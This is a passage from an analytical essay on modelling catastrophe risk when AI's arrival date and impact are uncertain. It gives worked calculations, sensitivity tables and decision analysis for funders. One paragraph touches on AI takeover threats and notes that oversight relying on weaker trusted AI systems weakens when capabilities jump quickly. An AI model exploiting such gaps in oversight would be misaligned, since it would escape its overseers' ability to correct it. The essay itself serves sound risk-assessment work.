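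| Decisive transition | Possibly 20–30% a year, but not necessarily | New rates for the survivors | A one-off chance of extinction, security or survival in a changed world |

The three-state chain, with yearly chances of 0.2% for extinction and 0.8% for security, shows how assumptions about AI's impact change a model's results. Without AI, the eventual chance of extinction is 20%, and it stays there if AI is an ordinary tool. It rises to 43% if AI triples the other dangers from the start, and falls to 8% if AI cuts them to a third. If AI instead brings a decisive transition immediately, with a 10% chance of extinction, a 60% chance of security, and otherwise no change to the old probabilities, the eventual chance of extinction is 16%.

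Arepo's "business as usual" after AGI covers both of the first two levels, AI as an ordinary tool and AI as a changer of other risks, since he allowed for people using the new tool as a weapon. It is better to separate them, because slow growth is evidence against some kinds of decisive transition but hardly helps to distinguish between these two levels. For AI to be an ordinary tool, it must have little effect on nuclear war, pandemics and infrastructure, or its good and bad effects must happen to cancel out. That is a much stronger claim than low growth, and a user who finds the economists convincing would still need a separate reason to believe it.

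The levels can also follow one another. AI may remain an ordinary tool for some years, then start to change the risk of pandemics, and bring about a decisive transition only decades later or never, so a model needs a separate date for each change. Even if AI never takes over or doubles the growth rate, the world could still spend a long time at the middle level.

The evidence on how a decisive transition would turn out is almost entirely opinion. Willis and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers whose median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5%. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at about 5%, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points. These figures are far below the 48% in the earlier Metaculus forecast that Arepo consulted. The questions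 differed, but not by enough to explain the gap. Forecasters on such sites also have little reason to predict extinction, because they would not be alive to receive points for a correct forecast.

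## A worked example of turning the evidence into model inputs

A catastrophe model can represent AI with about half a dozen numbers. The example below, which can be checked on a calculator, estimates the chance of a catastrophe within a century when AI may arrive early, late or not at all, and may or may not change the other dangers. Every weight is illustrative, and users should replace them all.

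### Which comes first?

Let h be the yearly hazard from everything except AI, here 0.2%, and let H be the horizon, 100 years. AI arrives at a constant yearly rate λ, as Clancy assumes for exits from the present regime. If the median wait is M years, λ is ln 2 divided by M. For now, we assume that AI's arrival permanently ends the other dangers.

The chance that neither AI nor another catastrophe has come by year t is e^(−(h+λ)t). Multiplying this by h gives the rate at which catastrophes come first in that year, and adding up the whole century gives

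h/(h + λ) × (1 − e^(−(h+λ)H)).

The first factor is the chance that the catastrophe comes before AI, given that at least one of the two happens within the century. The second is the chance that at least one of them does. With a median wait for AI of 10 years, the factors are 0.0280 and 0.999. With a median wait of 50 years, they are 0.126 and 0.795. If AI never arrives, λ is zero and the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−hH).

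| Case | Yearly rate of arrival | Another catastrophe comes first | Weight | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, median wait 10 years | 6.93% | 2.8% | 50% | 1.4 points |
| Late, median wait 50 years | 1.39% | 10.0% | 30% | 3.0 points |
| Never within the century | 0 | 18.1% | 20% | 3.6 points |

The total risk is 8.0%. The "never" case has a fifth of the weight but accounts for 45% of the risk. Moving ten percentage points of weight from it to the early case lowers the total to 6.5%, because the risk is 2.8% in the early case and 18.1% in the "never" case.

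These weights imply a 29% chance of AI within ten years and a 69% chance by 2100. The single survey-based hazard of 2.2% a year implies 20% and 80%, so the mixture has more very early arrivals and more very late ones. Over a century, the risk from other catastrophes is nearly the same under the mixture (8.0%) and the single hazard (7.6%). Over 300 years, it is 14.2% under the mixture and 8.3% under the single hazard, and the "never" case accounts for almost two-thirds of the mixture's total. A single constant rate is therefore adequate only for users with short horizons.

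### Why the averaging has to come last

Running the model on each of the three cases and then combining the results gives the correct risk of 8.0%. Averaging the arrival rates first and running the model once gives a rate of 3.9% a year and a risk of only 4.8%. Averaging the rates also nearly eliminates the chance of a very long wait, as it does when combining forecasters.

Entering the median date is about as bad. Under the mixture, AI has even odds of arriving within about 25 years. The risk is 4.9% if AI arrives after exactly 25 years, and 6.4% if it arrives at a constant rate with a median of 25 years. The other dangers accumulate each year until AI arrives, so their total depends mainly on the average wait, which a few very long waits raise far above the median. The mixture's average wait is 43 years when waits are capped at a century.

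Ord's essay for Forethought cites Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, which gives a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Ord points out that the next term is the most likely, but someone who planned only for that term would ignore the other 65% of the probability.

Keeping the cases separate also makes their weights easy to update. If twenty years pass without AI, the weight on the early case falls from 50% to 23%, while the weight on the late case rises from 30% to 41% and the weight on the "never" case from 20% to 36%.

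### Adding what AI changes

Now drop the assumption that AI always ends the other dangers. Suppose that 30% of arrivals are modest and leave those dangers as they were, like the ordinary tool among the three levels of transformativeness. In those worlds the century's risk is 18.1%, whatever the date of arrival. The total is therefore

0.7 × 8.0% + 0.3 × 18.1% = 11.1%.

If AI doubles the other dangers in those worlds, the date matters again. A civilisation in which AI arrives in year t faces a cumulative hazard of ht beforehand and 2h(H − t) afterwards. Averaging over all possible arrival dates gives a chance of getting through the century of

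e^(−(h+λ)H) + λ · e^(−2hH) · (1 − e^(−(λ−h)H)) / (λ − h).

The first term covers worlds in which nothing has happened by the end of the century, and the second covers worlds in which AI has arrived and people have survived the doubled danger. Subtracting from 1 gives a risk of 31.0% in the early case and 25.1% in the late one. The "never" case stays at 18.1%. Weighting the three gives 26.7%, and the total is

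0.7 × 8.0% + 0.3 × 26.7% = 13.6%.

Early arrival is now the worst case for these worlds because it leaves more years of doubled danger. Someone who knew only that AI was coming soon couldn't say whether the threat from nuclear war and pandemics had risen or fallen.

AI's own danger is the last piece. The chance that AI arrives within the century and before any other catastrophe is λ/(h + λ) times the same second factor as before. That is 97% in the early case, 70% in the late case and zero in the third, or 69% on average. If 70% of arrivals are transformative and each carries a 5% chance of extinction, AI itself adds

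0.694 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 2.4%.

If the other dangers are unchanged in the modest worlds, the total risk is 13.5%. We can add the two parts because they can't both happen. An AI that causes extinction on arrival does so only in worlds where no other catastrophe has already happened.

### When early AI is a different kind of AI

The 5% applies whether AI arrives in three years or in eighty, which is hard to believe. The research note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* compares worlds in which AI takes over all of AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045, and gives several reasons why the date and the outcome should be correlated.

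If AI comes early, its abilities will probably grow faster once it starts improving itself, so institutions will have less warning. The most promising ways of preventing a takeover use weaker, trusted AI systems to watch and train stronger ones, and these methods work less well when abilities jump. The main reason to think early AI might be safer is that today's systems learn from human writing and may therefore be unusually easy to align, while AI that arrives in 2045 might learn in some other way.

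Later arrival also means more years in which something else can go wrong. Of the two contributors who supply numbers, Mia puts the chance of another catastrophe at 3% if arrival is in 2027 and 5% if it is in 2045, and Will puts it at 1.5% and 4.5%. Both assume that people avoid an AI takeover and an extreme concentration of power. Over those 18 years, the chance rises by an average of 0.11 to 0.17 percentage points a year, which is close to the 0.2% in the example. Mia describes her figures as guesses, so the agreement gives only limited support for that figure.

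Their estimates of the value of the future rise and then fall as the arrival date gets later. They estimate that a world that avoids takeover is worth 30–50% more if the arrival date is 2035 than if it is 2027, and 55–90% more than if it is 2045. Very early arrival makes it easier for a small group to seize power, and very late arrival gives authoritarian governments more influence. A correlation coefficient between date and value can't describe this relationship, so entering the impact separately for each case is simpler.

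In the worked example, the correlation between when AI arrives and the chance of extinction on arrival changes the total risk very little. If that chance is 8% in the early case and zero in the late one, instead of 5% in both, the average stays at 5% and the total rises only from 13.5% to 13.8%. But the correlation does change whether delay raises or lowers the total. With a uniform 5%, moving ten points of weight from the early case to the late one raises the total by 0.4 points, because people are exposed to the other dangers for longer. With 8% and zero, the same shift lowers it very slightly. A user who only wants the overall risk could therefore ignore the correlation, but ignoring it could lead a user to conclude wrongly that later AI would be more dangerous.

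Even if the sign is right, it doesn't settle whether governments should delay AI, because the 8% applies to worlds where AI turns out to be easy to build, and delaying it wouldn't make it hard to build.

Correlation can also affect the other dangers. If AI doubles them in 30% of arrivals, their total is 13.6% when those arrivals are spread evenly over the early and late cases, 14.8% when they are all in the early case, and 11.7% when they are all in the late case.

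### Finding the inputs that matter

The easiest test is to change one input at a time and leave the others alone. The ranges here are again illustrations:

| Input | Low and high values | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly hazard from other dangers | 0.05% and 0.5% | 5.5% to 26.7% |
| Extinction on transformative arrival | 1% and 30% | 11.5% to 25.6% |
| Multiplier on other dangers in modest worlds | one third and 3 | 11.5% to 18.2% |
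| Share of arrivals that are modest | 10% and 60% | 12.2% to 15.5% |
| Weight on "never" | 5% and 40% | 12.6% to 14.7% |
| Median wait in the early case | 5 and 20 years | 13.0% to 14.3% |

The two timeline inputs change the total least, because earlier AI leaves less time for other catastrophes but also brings forward AI's own danger, and these effects partly cancel. In the first version of the example, where AI was always benign, the same change in the weight on "never" raised the total from 6.1% to 10.6%. Whether the timeline is worth more research therefore depends on what the user believes about AI's impact.

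*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models how civilisations collapse and recover. For seven scenarios prone to collapse, it tests each input that people could influence. Resource depletion usually causes the collapse, but in one scenario outside shocks are the main danger and the hazard rate matters most. Here too, a ranking of inputs from one scenario can't be assumed to hold in another.

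Changing one input at a time also misses how inputs interact. In the table, raising the multiplier to 3 adds 4.7 points to the total, and raising the modest share to 60% adds 2.0. Doing both adds 11.4 points, more than the sum of 6.7, because the higher multiplier then applies to twice as many worlds.

Monte Carlo sampling deals with this by varying all the inputs at once. A program draws a yearly hazard from the user's distribution, then one of the three cases, then an arrival date from that case's rate, and then an impact from the range the user thinks plausible for that case. It records whether a catastrophe happens and starts again. After 10,000 runs, chance would typically move a 13.5% result by only about 0.3 percentage points. Drawing the impact from a range specific to the case preserves the correlation between them. If the program drew the two independently, it would produce too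 many runs in which AI arrives next year and progress is slow and orderly.

A version with only two uncertain inputs is small enough to do by hand. Let the yearly hazard be 0.05%, 0.2% or 0.5%, and the chance of extinction on arrival 1%, 5% or 30%, with each value equally likely. The total risk in the nine combinations is:

| | Extinction on arrival 1% | 5% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly hazard 0.05% | 3.5% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
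| Yearly hazard 0.2% | 11.5% | 13.5% | 25.6% |
| Yearly hazard 0.5% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 38.1% |

The average risk is 18.6%, but using the middle value of each input gives 13.5%. Both input ranges extend further above their middle values than below them, so a model that uses only the middle values will understate the risk. About two-thirds of the variance comes from the yearly hazard and one-third from AI's danger on arrival. On these assumptions, better evidence about nuclear war and pandemics would narrow the range of results more than better evidence about AI.

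That ranking depends on the ranges. Someone who is almost sure that the yearly hazard is between 0.1% and 0.3% would get the opposite ranking. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* recommends stating this kind of uncertainty as explicit probability distributions, which at least lets other people see which range they disagree with.

### Changing the order of events

All these tests change the numbers but not the equations, so they cover only what Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, calls parameter uncertainty. A companion essay examines structural uncertainty and shows how much one structural assumption can matter.

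The essay starts from a model that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021. In this model, several things have to happen in turn before AI causes a catastrophe, and multiplying their probabilities gives the overall risk. The model doesn't include timing, so it can't represent a world in which AI would eventually have caused a catastrophe but researchers solved the alignment problem first.

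The revised model keeps Carlsmith's steps but attaches a waiting time to each. It then works out whether a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster comes first. The inputs come from a small 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. Their median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. If the model uses only the medians, alignment is always solved a few years too late to prevent the catastrophe. But about a fifth of the respondents expected alignment to be solved first, and when the model draws from the whole range of answers, the estimated risk from out-of-control AI falls from 9.8% to 6.7%.

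In a simpler model, where both events occur at constant rates with median waits of 33 and 38 years, alignment would come first 46% of the time, even though it has the later median. The revised model gives a lower probability, probably in part because it treats respondents who gave no date for alignment as thinking it impossible.

The one-third reduction is a good demonstration but a weak estimate. The model treats alignment as a single event that reduces the danger to zero, but researchers may instead make gradual progress that never quite finishes. Some of the probability removed from AI catastrophe also shifts to other disasters, such as nuclear war or a permanent totalitarian government, so the overall risk of catastrophe falls by less than a third. The essay's more convincing result is that, in its model, inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halves the risk from out-of-control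 AI. A model that doesn't track when events happen can't produce this effect.

Structural changes can also push the estimate up. Nate Soares objected in 2022 that Carlsmith's structure makes catastrophe look unlikely, since every step on the list has to go wrong. One could equally treat catastrophe as the default and list the things that have to go right to avoid it. With six independent steps at even odds, the first structure gives a 1.6% risk and the second gives 98.4%. Nobody would hold both sets of odds after thinking about them, but the example shows how much the choice of structure can affect the estimate before anyone debates the individual probabilities.

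Whether to treat the steps as independent is another structural choice. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a model in which humanity survives if any one of several layers of protection holds. He argues that someone with no reason to favour any particular probability should expect a higher risk than the model first suggests, because of how the layers depend on one another. Suppose four layers each have an even chance of failing. If they fail independently, all four fail 6% of the time. Now suppose the world is equally likely to be careless, so that each layer fails with 80% probability, or careful, so that each fails with 20%. Each layer still has an even chance of failing overall, but all four fail 21% of the time.

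### The shape of the hazard

Over longer periods, results depend most on how the hazard is assumed to change after the forecasts end. Suppose forecasters give a 5% chance of extinction by 2100. Three hazard curves that all fit this forecast give different chances over a thousand years. If the hazard falls to zero after 2100, the chance stays at 5%. If it halves in each later period as long as the one up to 2100, the chance is about 10%. If it stays constant, the chance is 50%.

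In a 2026 preprint, Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez does this much more thoroughly for unrecoverable collapse within a thousand years. The preprint compares a time-of-perils model, a Markov chain with competing dangers, and a causal model in which the hazard depends on how technological capability and governance develop. For each model, Sepulveda-Jimenez uses the survival record of *Homo sapiens* to bound natural risk and adjusts the rates to fit the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100. The median chance of collapse still ranges from about 1% to about 49% depending on the model's structure, a wider gap than the uncertainty within any of the models.

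Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single figure for such a distant horizon mostly reflects the modeller's choice of structure. That seems right, though the 1% is labelled "post-alignment" and so presumably describes a world where alignment is already solved. If so, part of the gap is a disagreement about what will happen to AI, and evidence on that may eventually arrive. Sepulveda-Jimenez also finds that the forecasts barely constrain the result once the modeller allows for doubt about whether "extinction" in the survey means the same as "collapse" in the model.

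Extrapolating from past disasters has the same problem. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal fits a line to deaths from terrorist attacks and extends it to human extinction, which gives a chance of 3 in a billion over fifty years. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the line has to extend another seven to reach extinction. Bending the line very slightly changes the answer about a thousandfold. titotal advises readers not to take the original figure very seriously.

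For some dangers, observation eventually corrects a bad model. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* gives the example of asteroids, where every year without an impact is evidence about the rate, and enough of that evidence will outweigh whatever an analyst first assumed. A catastrophe that has never happened has no comparable record. Years without an AI catastrophe would provide little evidence about whether to model it as a chain of failures or a chain of lucky escapes, at least until AI reaches the level at which the two models' predictions differ.

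A user can still test the model's structure, as well as its numbers, by building more than one version. The worked example assumes that transformative AI ends the other dangers on the day it arrives. If protection instead takes ten years to build and the old hazard continues in the meantime, the first total rises from 8.0% to 9.4%. This is about the same effect as moving ten points of weight between the "never" and early cases. The example also stops at the first catastrophe, so anyone who thinks a rebuilt civilisation might develop AI after a collapse needs to add more states.

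### How much detail a decision needs

A coarse treatment of AI is enough when AI would raise or lower the value of all the options being compared by about the same amount. For example, if two programmes to prevent nuclear war both start immediately and last equally long, early AI shortens the useful life of both, and their ranking stays the same whether AI arrives in 2030 or never.

Comparing options that take effect at different times requires at least a proper timeline for AI's arrival. The example's weights give an 83% chance that AI hasn't arrived after five years, 46% after thirty and 30% after eighty. A constant arrival rate with the same median gives only 11% after eighty years, which would make very slow projects look nearly worthless. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for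 AI's arrival.

Choosing between dangers that AI may affect differently, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, requires a separate multiplier for each. Choosing the month in which a company should pause development requires a month-by-month model like Gan's rather than a coarse one.

Some decisions hardly depend on the timeline. *Enough about AI timelines*, by the head of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that most changes in forecasts make no difference to someone with a strong intervention, and that a plan sensitive to every small change is probably too fragile. The first claim is right for small changes, and a model can show how large a change has to be before it matters. The second is too sweeping, because a vaccine factory that takes thirty years to pay for itself is sensitive to the timeline but could still be worth building in some scenarios.

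### Choosing when people dispute the weights

Suppose a funder can afford one of two programmes. The first reduces the yearly hazard from other dangers by a tenth. The second halves the chance of extinction when transformative AI arrives, from 5% to 2.5%. With the other inputs as before, they lower the century's risk by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Programme | Early AI | Late AI | Never |
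|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce other dangers | 0.68 | 1.13 | 1.65 |
| Make AI safer | 1.70 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Half the money to each | 1.19 | 1.17 | 0.83 |

With weights of 50%, 30% and 20% on the early, late and "never" cases, making AI safer is worth 1.21 points and reducing other dangers is worth 1.01. If the ratio of early to late stays the same, the two programmes are equally good when the weight on "never" is 29%. Two people who put that weight at 5% and 20% would fund the same programme, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement. If they put it at 20% and 40%, they would fund different programmes and would need to discuss that weight.

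A model can help in this way even when nobody trusts its output. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a policy dispute in California in which a model shifted the discussion to specific assumptions and aims. Eventually, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan that became state law. AI is a harder case because people disagree about the model's structure as well as its numbers.

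If people can't agree on the weights, they can look for an option that does reasonably well in every case. In the table, that option is the split, which never achieves less than 0.83 points, while the other two can fall to 0.68 and zero. The split also limits regret, the gap between an option's score and the best score available in the same case. The largest possible regret is 0.83 points for the split, 1.02 for reducing other dangers and 1.65 for making AI safer.

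Because returns here are proportional to spending, the split that provides this safety is never the best choice on expected value for anyone who has settled on weights, except at the exact point where all three options tie. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Ord, lists choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than maximise impact among the common mistakes. That warning is fair for a funder who has reasonable weights but avoids using them, and has less force when several parties must act together and none will accept another's weights. Returns also usually diminish, since the first million dollars in a neglected field tends to do more than the tenth, and a split can then maximise expected value too.

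An unlikely scenario can supply most of the expected value if its stakes are large enough. *How bad would human extinction be?* calculates the value of reducing risk in 20 scenarios and finds that it is finite in every one, so a scenario with a minuscule weight doesn't automatically outweigh the others. But a finite value can still be huge, as it is in Thorstad's model when the danger ends soon, and then even a 1% weight can be enough. The user should report the result for each scenario beside the average, so that readers can see when most of the average comes from one unlikely scenario.

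The weights can change as new evidence arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which RAND published in 2026, recommends deciding in advance what evidence would make planners revise their assumptions. It suggests two triggers for abandoning longer timelines: AI completing several-week software projects by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first may already be close for software work that is easy to check. The example also needs triggers in the other direction. If computing power grows for a long time without better performance on real work, weight should move towards the late and "never" cases.

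RAND also recommends basing each kind of action on the relevant evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, while help for displaced workers can wait for changes in the labour market. On this view, forecasters would help planners more if they answered conditional questions, such as how a particular treaty or investment would change the expected date. In the worked example, that means estimating how a policy changes each row of the table, including rows the policy's supporters think unlikely.
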